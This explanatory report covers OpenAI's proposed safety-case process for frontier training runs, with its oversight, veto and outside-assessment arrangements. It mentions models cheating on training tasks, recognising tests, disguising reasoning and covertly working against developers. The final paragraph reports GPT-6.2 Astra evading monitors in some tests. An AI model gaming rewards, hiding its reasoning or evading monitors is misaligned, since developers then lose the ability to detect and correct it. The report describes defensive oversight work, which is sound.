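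On 28 September, the day of the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, so a company could satisfy them and still have no argument for releasing the model or letting its own staff use it.

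The documentation has to cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repairing training tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that exploit their tests. Developers would track how often models recognise tests and block the run if that rate reaches a set level. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. OpenAI also wants developers to attack their own sandboxes and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

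卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives more detail about who decides. Someone outside the team that prepared the case looks for gaps in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

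Much of this resembles the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. It would also address some problems with test records, because a dissenter could point out that 10,000 trials were really 100, or that the model recognised most of them as tests. None of it requires fully explaining the model's internal computation. However, everyone with a veto works for a company that gains from continuing. By September OpenAI was introducing the measures internally, and in November it said its safety-case process would slow releases.

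In November OpenAI also brought in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. Goodfire's researchers will look inside the models for extra evidence. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

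Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training gave models no incentive for it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is much weaker evidence if models can plan to deceive their developers without monitors detecting it. The fourth claim most needs outside evidence, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests.
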